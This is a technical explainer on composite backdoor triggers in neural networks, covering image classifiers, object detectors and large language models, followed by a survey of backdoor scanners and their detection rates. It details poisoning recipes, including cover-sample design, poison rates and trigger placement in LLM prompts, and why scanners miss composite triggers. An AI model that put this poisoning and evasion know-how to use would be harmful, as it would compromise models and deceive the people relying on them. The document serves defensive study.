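A composite trigger has two or more keys and should work only when all of them are present. It appeals to attackers mainly because users are less likely to set it off by accident. Each key can also be ordinary as long as the combination is rare, so the trigger doesn't have to look odd. Training is difficult because if the keys always appear together in the training data, the network can learn to respond to just one of them.

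### Composite triggers, multi-trigger backdoors and merged patterns

Three designs that use several patterns and a single target class are easy to confuse. Suppose the patterns are a red square and a blue square:

| Squares on the image | Composite trigger | Multi-trigger backdoor | Merged pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | Correct class | Target class | Either |
| Blue only | Correct class | Target class | Either |
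| Both | Target class | Target class | Target class |

A composite trigger might activate the backdoor only when an image contains both a red square and a blue square, whereas either square would be enough in a multi-trigger backdoor. A merged pattern is a single-feature trigger in two parts. The attacker puts both squares on every poisoned image to give the network a stronger signal, and does not care whether one square alone activates the backdoor.

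In the scoring example for class-specific triggers, an image scored 8 for its true class. With a merged pattern, the red square might add 9 points to the target's score and the blue square only 2. The red square alone would then trigger the backdoor, even though every poisoned image contained both squares.

All three designs can have a success rate near 100% on images with both squares, so a tester also needs images with only one. The designs also differ in what a defender can learn from a single pattern. Either square activates a multi-trigger backdoor, but making the network ignore that square may leave the other one working. One key of a composite trigger has no effect alone, so a defender who tries it will see an apparently clean model. (The TrojAI models with up to four triggers, each with its own target, fit none of these designs. They contain several separate backdoors.)

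### An aeroplane and a car make a bird

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, made triggers out of things that the network already recognises. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labels aeroplanes and cars, but labels a picture containing both as a bird. Any aeroplane and any car can form the trigger, whereas a sticker used as a trigger has to look roughly the same each time.

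The attack exploits the fact that when a picture shows features of two classes, a classifier tends to give both classes high scores, even though it outputs only one. The network can therefore already detect both sets of features, and the poisoned data only has to teach it a new response to the combination. Lin and colleagues call the result an "XOR-like condition", but the backdoor produces the label "bird" when a picture shows both an aeroplane and a car, which is an AND condition.

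CIFAR-10 pictures usually show one object each, so the group made poisoned samples by joining half of an aeroplane picture to half of a car picture. This leaves a sharp line down the middle, which the network could learn as the trigger, just as it would a sticker. To prevent this, the group used three kinds of training image:

| Kind | Content | Label | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | One ordinary picture | Its own class | An aeroplane or a car alone as the trigger |
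| Mixed | Two joined halves from the same class | That class | The join alone as the trigger |
| Poisoned | Half an aeroplane, half a car | Bird | |

The mixed images are cover samples for the join. They come from all ten classes, so the join no longer predicts any one label. The normal pictures of aeroplanes and cars are cover samples for the two keys. The attacker doesn't need to make them because both keys are already classes in the dataset.

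Lin and colleagues tested whether the mixed images were necessary by training more networks with one kind of image left out. They then ran ABS, a scanner that looks for suspicious neurons and reconstructs a possible trigger from them. The last two columns give the share of clean images that the reconstructed trigger caused the network to misclassify, first when the trigger was a pattern of pixels and then when it was a filter over the whole image.

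| Training images | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Pixel pattern | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal only | 82.7% | | 24% | 0% |
| Normal, mixed and poisoned | 82.4% | 80.8% | 22% | 0% |
| Normal and poisoned | 81.2% | 98.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Mixed and poisoned | 78.7% | 79.9% | 0% | 100% |

Without the mixed images, the network learned to respond to the join. This became clear when the scanner reconstructed a straight line that sent every clean picture to the wrong class. The attack's success rate rose from 80.8% to 98.4%, but it could not reveal the problem because the test pictures had joins too. Leaving out the normal images caused a similar problem, which the group attributes to ABS picking up the joins as a filter.

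The mixed images always join two pictures of the same class, so none of them shows an aeroplane beside a dog with a correct label. A network could therefore fit all three kinds of image by learning to label any two different objects side by side as a bird. The main results don't include a false activation rate for an aeroplane paired with an object that isn't part of the trigger.

There is some indirect evidence against that broad rule. While testing a possible defence, the group joined pictures from randomly chosen classes. When one half was an aeroplane, the network's most common output was "aeroplane", followed by "bird". If any pair of different objects activated the backdoor, "bird" should have come first. Second place is roughly what we would expect if the aeroplane had to be paired with a car, because one partner in ten would be a car and about 80% of those pairs would activate the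 backdoor. This rules out the broadest rule, but some partners other than cars may still have activated the backdoor.

### Seven tasks

Lin and colleagues tested composite triggers on seven tasks. In some tests, the input contained only the two keys, as in the aeroplane example. In others, they added both keys to an input from a third class, for example by placing two people in the background of someone else's portrait.

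| Task | Example of keys and target | Accuracy without backdoor | Accuracy with backdoor | Success, keys only | Success, keys added to another input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | Aeroplane and car → bird | 82.7% | 82.4% | 80.8% | |
| Traffic signs | Two signs → a third sign | 94.5% | 94.0% | 85.6% | |
| Faces | Two people → a third person | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| News topics | World news and sport → business | 89.7% | 88.5% | 89.2% | 84.1% |
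| Object detection, COCO | Person under an umbrella → traffic light | 0.568 | 0.567 | 0.721 | |
| Object detection, VOC | Person with a dog → motorbike | 0.737 | 0.734 | 0.678 | |
| Object detection, ILSVRC | Keyboard and mouse → toaster | 0.646 | 0.632 | 0.536 | |

The object-detection figures are mean average precision, averaged over two or three triggers per dataset. This score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both how many objects the detector finds and how many of its boxes are right. The paper's overall success rate of 76.5% averages these scores with the percentages for the four classification tasks, so it isn't really a success rate. The average for those four tasks alone is about 85%.

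Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points. The success rates are lower than those of many single-patch triggers, which often exceed 95%. Lin and colleagues attribute the slightly lower success in the last column to the rest of the input, which still raises the score for its true class.

The group also tested whether the face and text triggers depend on the computer-made joins. They combined faces by hand in an image editor, and the backdoor worked on 8 of 9 pictures that showed only the two key people and on 7 of 9 that also showed someone else. For the topic classifier, they wrote a few passages that moved naturally from one key topic to the other, which also triggered the backdoor. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that the networks had learned more than the joins.

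Object detection gives stronger evidence because photographs often contain several objects, so the group could train on pictures in which the keys already appeared together. These pictures had no join to hide, so the training data didn't need mixed images. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, the umbrella trigger scored 0.769 after training on natural photographs and 0.727 after training on artificial combinations.

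The umbrella trigger also depends on how its keys are arranged, so the arrangement acts as an additional key. The umbrella has to be above the person's head, and the two have to overlap in the picture. In one example, people stand near an umbrella that nobody is holding overhead, and the detector behaves normally.

### The margin example with any number of keys

The two-feature margin example extends to a trigger with n keys. Let x₁ be 1 if the first key is present and 0 if it is absent, and so on up to xₙ. The classifier computes

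score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and gives the attacker's output if the score is positive. As before, the nearest examples on either side of the boundary score +1 and −1.

A poisoned sample has every key and must score at least +1. A cover sample that lacks only key i must score −1 or less. Nothing else differs between them, so the weight wᵢ must be at least 2. With one such cover sample for every key, the widest-margin rule gives every key a weight of exactly 2 and sets b to 1 − 2n. An input with k keys then scores

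2k + 1 − 2n

For three keys, the scores are:

| Keys present | Score | Output | Does training need this case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | Attacker's | Yes |
| 2 | −1 | Correct | Yes, once for each missing key |
| 1 | −3 | Correct | No |
| 0 | −5 | Correct | No |

Each further missing key lowers the score by another 2 points, so inputs missing more than one key don't trigger the backdoor, even if the training data has no cover samples for them. The attacker therefore needs only n kinds of cover sample, rather than one for each of the 2ⁿ − 2 ways to include some but not all of the keys. With five keys, the attacker needs 5 kinds instead of 30, and with ten keys, 10 instead of 1,022.

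The important cover samples are those missing exactly one key. If the cover samples for a three-key trigger contained only one key each, the widest-margin weights would be (1, 1, 1) with b = −2, and an input with two keys would score 0, which is on the decision boundary. If the training data included the other two-key cases but not the one with only the first two keys, the third key would get a weight of zero and the first two would be enough to activate the backdoor.

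The same calculation explains the problem with the join if we treat the aeroplane, the car and the join as three features. If the training data contains joined aeroplane-car pictures labelled "bird" and ordinary pictures with correct labels, the widest-margin rule gives the join a weight of 4/3 and each object a weight of 2/3, with b = −5/3. A joined picture with an aeroplane but no car scores +1/3 and is classified as "bird". A natural photograph of an aeroplane and a car, without a join, scores −1/3 and is not classified as "bird". Adding joined pictures of two aeroplanes and of two cars changes the weights to 2 for each object and 0 for the join, with b = −3. The natural photograph then scores +1 and is classified as "bird", as the attacker intended.

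This assumes that each key adds to the score independently. A deep network can learn a less regular rule, such as responding to one key alone but not to two, so n kinds of cover sample may not be enough in practice. The margin also shrinks as 1/(2√n), from about 0.35 with two keys to 0.22 with five, which suggests that longer combinations are harder to learn precisely. Lin and colleagues did find that the attack's success rate fell slightly as they added people to the face trigger.

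### Two words in different parts of a prompt

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, used cover samples, which they call "negative" samples, for every incomplete combination of keys. With n keys, they count 2ⁿ − 2 kinds, but by the additive argument, n kinds are enough. Most of their tests used two keys, where both counts equal two, so those tests can't show whether the extra kinds help.

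Each prompt had an instruction, such as a request to identify the sentiment of a sentence, and an input, the sentence. The trigger had two keys, an ordinary word in the instruction and another in the input. When both words were in the right places, the model was supposed to answer "joy" whatever the sentence expressed. An answer of "joy" counted as a false activation if the trigger was incomplete or misplaced and the sentence wasn't joyful.

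The results below are for LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with poisoned samples equal to 10% of the original dataset. From left to right, the columns add more kinds of cover sample.

| Keys in the test prompt | Poisoned samples only | With missing-key samples | With misplaced-key samples too | Unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the right places (attack success) | 100% | 99.97% | 99.93% | 16.50% |
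| Instruction key only | 1.86% | 2.37% | 1.42% | 2.29% |
| Input key only | 99.96% | 2.61% | 1.66% | 2.41% |
| Both in the instruction | 95.22% | 44.25% | 1.42% | 2.97% |
| Both in the input | 100% | 22.62% | 1.74% | 2.81% |
| Both, in swapped places | 93.95% | 3.01% | 1.23% | 2.49% |

Without cover samples, the input word alone activated the backdoor almost every time and the instruction word had no effect, so the trigger was not composite even though every poisoned sample contained both words. The input word still activated the backdoor 93.83% of the time when it was moved to the instruction. In the margin example, two keys that always occur together get equal weights, but the language model put nearly all the weight on one of them. This imbalance could not be seen from the model's 100% success rate.

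Missing-key samples fixed the response to a single word but not the response to two misplaced words. The intended trigger has a position condition as well as two keys, and those samples never showed both words in the wrong places. Once Huang and colleagues added such cases, every false activation rate was below that of the unpoisoned model. The remaining errors are therefore probably ordinary mistakes about sentiment. (The 16.50% in the table's first row includes sentences that really were joyful.)

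The 10% figure understates how much of the training data the attacker altered, because it includes only the poisoned samples. The full method also adds five sets of cover samples, each the same size as the poisoned set. Together, the poisoned and cover samples equal 60% of the size of the original dataset, or 37.5% of the combined training set.

With the full set of cover samples and 10% poisoned samples, the attack succeeded almost every time on five models and three text datasets, with false activation rates close to zero. The attack was less precise with fewer samples. On GPT-J-6B with 1% poisoned samples, the success rate was 81.50% and the instruction key alone activated the backdoor 32.94% of the time. With 3%, success rose to 96.17% and false activation fell to 3.44%, but halving the cover samples raised false activation to about 35%. Tang and colleagues' traffic-sign trigger needed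 far fewer cover samples for each poisoned one.

Huang and colleagues also combined a word in a question with a red patch in an image. With 10% poisoned samples, the attack success rate was above 92% and the false activation rate was below 10%. The patch alone almost never activated the backdoor at any poisoning rate they tried, but at some rates the word alone activated it in more than 60% of cases. They suggest that a meaningful word gives a language model a stronger signal than a plain red square.

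They also tried three and four keys by putting up to two words in each part of the prompt. Success stayed near 100%, but they don't report false activation rates for these triggers, so it is unclear whether the models needed every key.

### A token and a length condition

A key doesn't have to be something in the text. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, used the length of the prompt. Language models have to encode the position of each token to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so information about length is available inside the network. The researchers combined a length condition with a more conventional key, the meaningless token "cf" at the start of the prompt. Their training data covered all four combinations:

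| | Shorter than the threshold | At or above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No token | Normal output | Normal output |
| Token | Normal output | Attacker's output |

This includes both cases with one missing key, so by the margin argument, a composite trigger should work. In practice, the token dominated. When the researchers used 300 examples of each combination containing at least one key and 3,000 clean examples, the backdoor began to respond to prompts that had the token but were too short.

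According to Wen and colleagues, this happens because the token is distinctive and either present or absent, while length varies continuously and has a weaker effect. The model represents neighbouring positions similarly, so a prompt just below the length threshold looks much like one just above it.

The continuous scale also changes which cover samples are useful. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 90 tokens but the longest "too short" example in training has 50. The data would fit a boundary at 60 or 70 just as well as one at 90. Adding a "too short" example with 89 tokens would rule out those lower boundaries.

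The researchers therefore included more examples with lengths near the threshold. The backdoor then activated reliably above the threshold, while below it the model produced the attacker's output at close to the rate of a clean model, even when the token was present. They present these results as curves without percentages, and they tested one token and one length condition.

They conclude that length is an independent signal that an attacker can combine with other triggers. In their other experiments, length does activate a backdoor without the token, but token and length were clearly not independent during training, since the token weakened the model's use of length. In a separate test with a length-only trigger, extra examples near the threshold made the boundary sharper but reduced the highest success rate. They may similarly reduce the composite trigger's highest success rate, though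 this isn't obvious from the curves.

### When triggers suppress one another

Cover samples can also suppress the backdoor when the full trigger is present. Huang and colleagues' trigger succeeded only 50.27% of the time on LLaMA-30B with 5% poisoned samples and the full set of cover samples, although its false activation rates were below 1%. It succeeded 96.53% of the time with 3% poisoned samples and every time with 10%. Huang and colleagues suspect the model had partly learned to treat the keys as a sign that it should answer normally. The dip is hard to interpret because success did not rise steadily with the share of poisoned samples on some other models either.

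In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found interference between separate triggers. They studied backdoors that a model's owner installs openly. They gave each model four triggers, one each for refusing unsafe requests, adopting a set style, identifying the model and unlocking privileged answers. Each trigger had its own output, so these were four single-feature triggers rather than parts of a composite one.

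In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, all four triggers worked nearly as well together as they had in models with only one trigger. In Gemma-2-9B, the trigger for privileged answers became much less reliable, while the other three still worked. Li and colleagues conclude that stronger behaviours can suppress weaker ones because they share the network's internal resources.

That explanation is plausible, but the affected trigger was already the weakest. As the only trigger in Gemma-2-9B, it worked 82% of the time, compared with at least 94% for each of the others. Further training on other tasks might have weakened it without any direct competition between triggers. The result is only loosely relevant to composite triggers, whose keys all lead to the same output, but it does show that adding a second trigger can change how well the first one works, and that this varies from model to model.

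### When the combination occurs by chance

The false activation rate counts only activations by incomplete triggers. A composite trigger can have a rate of zero and still go off in normal use if all its keys happen to appear together. If two unrelated words each occur in 1% of prompts, both will occur in about 0.01%, but related words or objects appear together much more often.

For their object detectors, Lin and colleagues looked for combinations that already occurred in the datasets. On average, the poisoned photographs made up about 0.7% of the COCO training set. In a similar stream of pictures, at least 7 in every 1,000 would meet the trigger condition without an attacker. People under umbrellas are especially common in wet weather, so a user of the detector with that trigger might soon notice traffic lights in the wrong places. The aeroplane-and-car trigger would cause much less trouble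 on CIFAR-10, where each picture has one main object.

A backdoor that requires more features should activate by accident less often. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) use triggers of one to five ordinary keywords, all of which must appear in a query. They state that longer combinations reduce false positives.

A network can also learn a combination of features more easily than either feature alone. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) studied networks that predict the paths of nearby vehicles for a self-driving car. One trigger was a car about 25 metres ahead of or behind the vehicle whose path the network was predicting. The attacker wanted the network to predict that this vehicle would brake.

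Ordinary cars are often in that position, so the trigger could go off without an attacker. The training data also contained many such cases in which the vehicle didn't brake, which contradicted the poisoned examples. Poisoning 30% of the data raised the average error on clean examples from 3.5 metres to 3.9 metres. A braking manoeuvre at a random position was an even worse trigger, with a clean error of more than 5 metres at the same poisoning rate.

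In preliminary tests, a trigger that combined a position with a manoeuvre worked about as well as the best alternative, in which one car copied another's movements. Messaoud and colleagues think the combination worked well because it gives the network clues about both place and time. It is probably also rarer in ordinary traffic than the position or the manoeuvre alone, which would leave fewer natural examples to contradict the poisoned ones.

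## Detecting a backdoor from the finished model

Someone who downloads a traffic-sign classifier usually receives the weights and perhaps a few clean images. They can't check the training data for poisoned samples, and they have no suspicious inputs to examine before the model is in use. They can still look for the trigger itself using trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for an input pattern that makes the model produce a given output. They then judge whether the pattern looks planted.

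### The smallest pattern for each label

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) introduced the best-known detector of this kind. In a traffic-sign model with no backdoor, a pattern that makes the model classify every sign as a speed-limit sign has to be large, because it must outweigh the features of all other signs. If the model contains a universal trigger for that class, a pattern the size of a sticker is enough. The smallest change that moves all images to the target class therefore can't be larger than the trigger, and it should be much smaller than the change needed for any other class.

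Neural Cleanse looks for this difference in three steps. The first is to pick a label t and treat it as the possible target. Using the mask k and pattern d from the trigger formula, the defender solves

minimise over k and d: average of loss(F((1 − k) · x + k · d), t) + α · |k|

The average runs over clean images x from all the other classes, and |k| is the sum of the values in the mask. The first term is small when the model gives the stamped images the label t. The second term penalises every extra pixel, and α sets the balance between the two. The optimisation changes the trigger while the weights stay fixed, the reverse of an attack, in which training changes the weights to fit a fixed trigger.

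The second step is to repeat this for every label, which gives one candidate trigger per class. The third is to look for a mask that is abnormally small. The anomaly index measures how far each mask's size lies from the median:

anomaly index = |size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the distances between the mask sizes and their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

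Suppose a model has five labels, whose masks cover 12, 60, 66, 70 and 80 pixels. The median is 66, and the distances from it are 54, 6, 0, 4 and 14, so the MAD is 6. The 12-pixel mask has an index of 54 ÷ 8.9, or about 6.1, so its label is the suspected target. The 80-pixel mask has an index of 1.6, and even a high index would not make its label a suspect, because only small masks are suspicious.

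The comparison works only if most labels are not backdoor targets, as Wang and colleagues assume, so it misses backdoors with many targets. When the method works, it also gives the defender an approximate copy of the trigger, which may be somewhat smaller than the attacker's. The defender can use that copy to filter inputs, remove the neurons that respond to it or train the model to ignore it.

### Near-chance results on class-specific triggers

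The first step searches for one pattern that works on images from every other class. If a sticker affects only stop signs, the pattern still has to move yield signs and all the others without the backdoor's help, so it will probably be about as large as the pattern for a clean label.

Tang and colleagues tested this on their 43 classes of traffic sign. They used each class in turn as the target and planted 32 different triggers for each, which gave 1,376 models. Every trigger had one source class and one target, so each model had one backdoored label for Neural Cleanse to detect and 42 clean ones.

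| | Target labels | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 89 | 3,096 |
| Not flagged | 1,287 | 54,696 |
| Share flagged | 6.5% | 5.4% |

Neural Cleanse did barely better than chance at finding target labels. Its recall, the share of target labels that it flagged, was 6.5%. Its precision, the share of flagged labels that were targets, was 2.8%, compared with 2.3% (1 in 43) for flagging labels at random. It flagged 89 target labels, and would have flagged about 74 if it had flagged them only as often as clean ones.

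It also flagged an average of 2.3 labels per model. A user checking only whether a model had any suspicious label would have received many warnings, nearly all about the wrong label. Every model in the test had a backdoor, so the results don't show how often a clean model would have produced the same warnings.

### Searching every pair of classes

The direct remedy is to run a separate search for each pair of source and target classes, using only images from the source class. For the pair "stop" and "speed limit", a sticker that works only on stop signs is then enough, because the search uses no other images. A trigger with seven source classes needs no special treatment, because it appears in seven pairs.

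Searching every pair of classes is slow because a model with N classes needs N × (N − 1) searches instead of N. A model with 43 classes has 1,806 pairs, and one with 1,000 classes has 999,000. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Neural Cleanse took more than 55 hours to look for a universal trigger in a model trained on ImageNet. If that model had 1,000 classes and each pair took as long as each label, searching all the pairs would take over six years. Neural Cleanse could not even finish searching the 506 pairs of a 23-class TrojAI model in 15 hours.

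To save time, Neural Cleanse can run ten steps of the search for each label and continue only with the labels that have the smallest masks. Shen and colleagues describe a 14-class model in which this discarded the true target, because its mask was still larger than most of the others after ten steps. Across four rounds of TrojAI models, this early selection gave an average accuracy of only 58%.

ABS scans for suspicious neurons instead of searching label by label. It greatly increases the activity of individual neurons and checks whether the model's answers all change to one class. It then reconstructs a trigger from the neurons with the strongest effect. But it too can discard the right candidate. In one TrojAI model, the neuron the backdoor used ranked 134th, and ABS examined only the top ten.

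K-Arm optimisation avoids making an early choice that it can't reverse. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts, favouring those that have paid well while still trying the others. Here each "arm" is one search, either for a universal trigger with a given target class or for a trigger with a given source and target class. With N classes, there are N + N × (N − 1) = N² arms.

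The scanner first gives every arm two rounds of optimisation, each of which finds a smaller trigger that still works. It then repeatedly chooses one arm for another round, favouring those whose triggers are small and still shrinking quickly. The choice is partly random, so an arm that starts badly can get another turn. In one example, the true target's trigger stayed larger than many others until the fifth round. The triggers for clean labels then stopped shrinking, while the true target's kept shrinking. The search ends when it finds a small enough trigger or runs out of time.

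This saves most of the work on unpromising pairs, but a million arms would still need two million rounds at two rounds each. K-Arm therefore also screens out unlikely arms beforehand. On about 4,000 TrojAI models, Shen and colleagues report accuracy improvements of 31% over Neural Cleanse and 20% over ABS. Their method is for small triggers, and they leave composite triggers and filters to future work.

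### Planted triggers and natural class features

Searching by pair also produces more false alarms. Two similar classes may differ only in a small symbol, so a small pattern can turn one into the other even in a clean model. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a 25-by-25-pixel patch, with an eye and beak like a junco's, that made a clean model label 78% of hummingbird pictures "junco". In one set of TrojAI models, Neural Cleanse flagged 180 of 252 backdoored models but also 332 of 552 clean ones.

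K-Arm distinguishes a backdoor from a natural similarity between two classes by searching for a trigger in both directions. If one small pattern makes the model label class A inputs as B, and another makes it label class B inputs as A, the classes are probably similar, because a planted trigger usually works in only one direction.

EX-RAY instead compares what happens inside the network. It takes a candidate trigger from another scanner and looks for two sets of internal features:

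- The first set distinguishes the source class from the target class. Swapping these features between a hummingbird picture and a junco picture should also swap the model's answers.
- The second set distinguishes source-class pictures with the candidate trigger from the same pictures without it.

For each set, EX-RAY searches for the smallest group of features that makes the swap work in both directions. It gives each feature a weight from 0 to 1, so the sets are two lists of numbers, M₁ and M₂. It classes the trigger as natural if

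sum of min(M₁, M₂) > β × the smaller of sum(M₁) and sum(M₂)

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. The left side measures the overlap. Suppose the network has four features and the two bird classes differ in the first two, so M₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0). A beak-like patch might give M₂ = (1, 0.5, 0, 0). The overlap is 1.5, which is all of the smaller set. A planted purple polygon might give M₂ = (0, 0.2, 1, 1), and the overlap is then only 0.2 out of 2. If the overlap is too small, EX-RAY also tests whether each set can do the other's job, since the search for a minimal set is imperfect.

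Liu and colleagues ran ABS with EX-RAY on three rounds of TrojAI models. They let ABS reconstruct large triggers, which finds more backdoors but also produces more false alarms for EX-RAY to remove.

| Round and trigger | Backdoored models found: ABS | With EX-RAY | Clean models flagged: ABS | With EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, polygon | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| 2, filter | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
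| 3, polygon | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| 3, filter | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| 4, polygon | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| 4, filter | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |

EX-RAY removed most of the false alarms, but it also cleared between 15% and 30% of the backdoored models that ABS had found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common backdoors are. If 10 of 1,000 downloaded models contained a backdoor, then at the rates in the table's first row, ABS alone would find about 9 of them and wrongly flag 391 clean models, while ABS with EX-RAY would find 7 and wrongly flag 34. The shorter list would be small enough to investigate, although most of the models on it would still be clean.

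EX-RAY fails when a planted trigger resembles a real difference between the classes. In one backdoored model, the source and target signs had red and white borders, and EX-RAY classed the trigger, a red polygon, as natural.

### Composite triggers

Lin and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and ABS on their composite backdoors and report that neither detected any, but the tests covered only some of their seven tasks. Neural Cleanse handles only image classifiers, so they tried it on three tasks, and on one of these, face recognition with 1,283 labels, it had not finished after four days. The version of ABS they used worked only on CIFAR-10.

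Neural Cleanse did not distinguish the backdoored models from the clean ones on the two tasks it completed. For CIFAR-10, the anomaly index averaged over ten runs was 1.37 for the clean model and 1.26 for the backdoored one. For traffic signs, the averages were 1.57 for the clean model and 1.60 for the backdoored one, also over ten runs. All four values are below the cut-off of 2.

The two scanners failed for different reasons. Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being much smaller than the natural features of a class. A composite trigger consists of natural features, such as an aeroplane and a car, so the reconstructed pattern was about as large as in a clean model. When the group planted an ordinary patch instead, the pattern quickly became exceptionally small. ABS relies on some neurons responding much more strongly to the trigger than to ordinary images. The composite trigger caused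 no obvious increase in response, because the network was already using neurons that respond to aeroplanes and cars.

Raising a scanner's size limit may let it find triggers that were previously too large. Liu and colleagues tried this on five models with composite backdoors and 20 clean models, all trained on CIFAR-10. When they raised ABS's limit to 600 pixels, well over half of a 1,024-pixel picture, ABS flagged all 25 models. EX-RAY then cleared 16 of the clean models and left all five backdoored ones flagged.

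This is encouraging, but five backdoored models are too few to establish a detection rate, and four of the nine remaining alarms were false. For the backdoor with the aeroplane-and-car trigger, the reconstructed pattern contained wheels and other parts of a car. A plausible explanation is that a search starting from aeroplane pictures has to add only the missing key, the car. A composite trigger made of two known classes then resembles a large class-specific trigger. This would not work if neither key appeared in the defender's clean images.

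Lin and colleagues joined pictures from random classes as part of a defence that looks for the keys directly. If mixtures containing an aeroplane and mixtures containing a car both produce "bird" unusually often, the two classes may be keys. The method separated six backdoored CIFAR-10 models from four clean ones.

A serious weakness of this method is that the defender needs to know how the attacker combined the pictures during training. Joining them differently gave low scores even for backdoored models. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of classes. Ten classes have 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, while the 1,283 people in the face task have 822,403 pairs and about 351 million groups of three. The method tests only pairs, and the researchers could not complete even those for the face model, which would have taken more than 11 hours.

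### Searching without seeing inside the model

The methods described so far need the model's weights, because they use gradients or examine neurons. Popovic and colleagues consider a defender who can only run the model. This defender knows some general forms that triggers take, such as patches, blended patterns, colour filters and warping, but not the particular trigger.

Their detector, DeBackdoor, uses each of these forms as a template and looks for the version that works best. The attack success rate is a poor guide for this search, because a slightly better patch may not change the label of any test image. DeBackdoor uses a smooth substitute:

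smooth success rate = average of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−λ · δ(x)))

Here δ(x) is the model's score for the attacker's class on the triggered image minus its highest score for any other class. The number λ controls how sharply the measure changes when the attacker's class becomes the highest-scoring one. An image close to changing its label now counts for more than one far from changing.

The search uses simulated annealing, which starts with a random trigger, changes it slightly and keeps the change if the smooth success rate rises. Early on, it also keeps many changes that lower the rate, which helps it escape local optima, but it does this less often as the search continues. If the best trigger has a high enough success rate, the defender concludes that the model has a backdoor. This test doesn't require the trigger to be smaller than those for other labels, so the detector can also handle models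 with many target labels.

For class-specific triggers, the search uses images from one source class at a time. The table gives the share of backdoored models each detector found when the trigger was a patch, first for universal triggers and then for triggers with one source class. False alarm rates were at most 5%.

| Detector | Small photographs | Traffic signs | 20 ImageNet classes | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
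| Neural Cleanse | 90% → 7% | 100% → 21% | 75% → 0% | 83% → 23% |
| ABS | 37% → 56% | 56% → 43% | 67% → 43% | 71% → 35% |
| FreeEagle | 98% → 71% | 99% → 89% | 99% → 74% | 97% → 78% |
| DeBackdoor | 100% → 88% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Neural Cleanse's steep drop in performance agrees with the traffic-sign results of Tang and colleagues. FreeEagle, which generates artificial internal representations for each class and looks for anomalies in how the model processes them, drops much less. Popovic and colleagues took most of the figures for the older detectors from the FreeEagle paper, so the detectors were not all tested under identical conditions. DeBackdoor also did less well on some other class-specific triggers. On traffic signs, it detected 76% of the models with blended-pattern triggers and 74% of those with filter triggers.

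Searching by pair remains slow. A patch search on a traffic-sign model took about a minute per label on one graphics processor. If each pair takes as long, searching all pairs would take about 30 hours for 43 classes and nearly two years for 1,000. The searches are independent, so a defender with many processors could run them in parallel.

The templates can detect triggers that they don't exactly match. DeBackdoor detected triggers made of noise that varies from image to image by searching for one fixed noise pattern, evidently because the attack had also taught the models to respond to fixed patterns. It also detected every backdoored model in a test where the trigger was a natural feature of one class, such as a green meadow behind a ram. Neural Cleanse detected none of these models, and FreeEagle detected 62%.

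A backdoor that works only some of the time is harder to catch with a fixed cut-off on success rate. Popovic and colleagues describe a smooth success rate above 95% as their standard threshold. For one kind of variable noise trigger on traffic signs, the reconstructed triggers averaged only 59.3%. Clean models averaged 10.2%, so the two groups were perfectly separable. But a defender with a single backdoored model and a 95% cut-off would probably have judged it clean. The object triggers that Casper and colleagues planted, such as the fork, succeeded less than half the time, so even a perfect reconstruction of the fork would fall below that cut-off.

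None of the eight attacks in these tests used a trigger made of two separate objects. In principle, a search guided by scores has an advantage in finding such triggers. In the margin example, each added key raises the score, even though the label changes only with the last one, so the search could assemble the trigger one key at a time. A deep network may not give such a steady signal, and the template would also have to allow for objects.

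### Detectors that learn from other models

Instead of searching for a trigger, a defender can learn what backdoored models have in common. Kolouri and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2020 with universal litmus patterns, a small set of artificial inputs. The builder of the detector collects many clean and backdoored models, then optimises the patterns and a small classifier together until the classifier can use a model's outputs on the patterns to tell which group it belongs to. To test a new model, the defender feeds it the patterns and gives its outputs to the classifier.

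The test takes only a few runs of the model, however many classes it has. Most of the computation comes earlier, because the builder has to train hundreds of models, as Lin and colleagues point out. The detector learns only from the backdoors in its collection, so if these all have universal triggers, there is no strong reason to expect it to recognise class-specific or composite ones. Popovic and colleagues report that another detector that learns from example models did poorly in a public competition because the backdoors it had trained on differed from those in the test. Shen and colleagues report that K-Arm was 27% more accurate than litmus patterns on TrojAI models.

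Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in the suspect model's weights without running the model, usually by comparing them with the weights of reference models. This can work well when the reference models closely match the suspect one. The best entry in the same competition used a classifier trained on the weights of 1,000 clean and backdoored models that the organisers had supplied, but few people who download a model will have such a collection.

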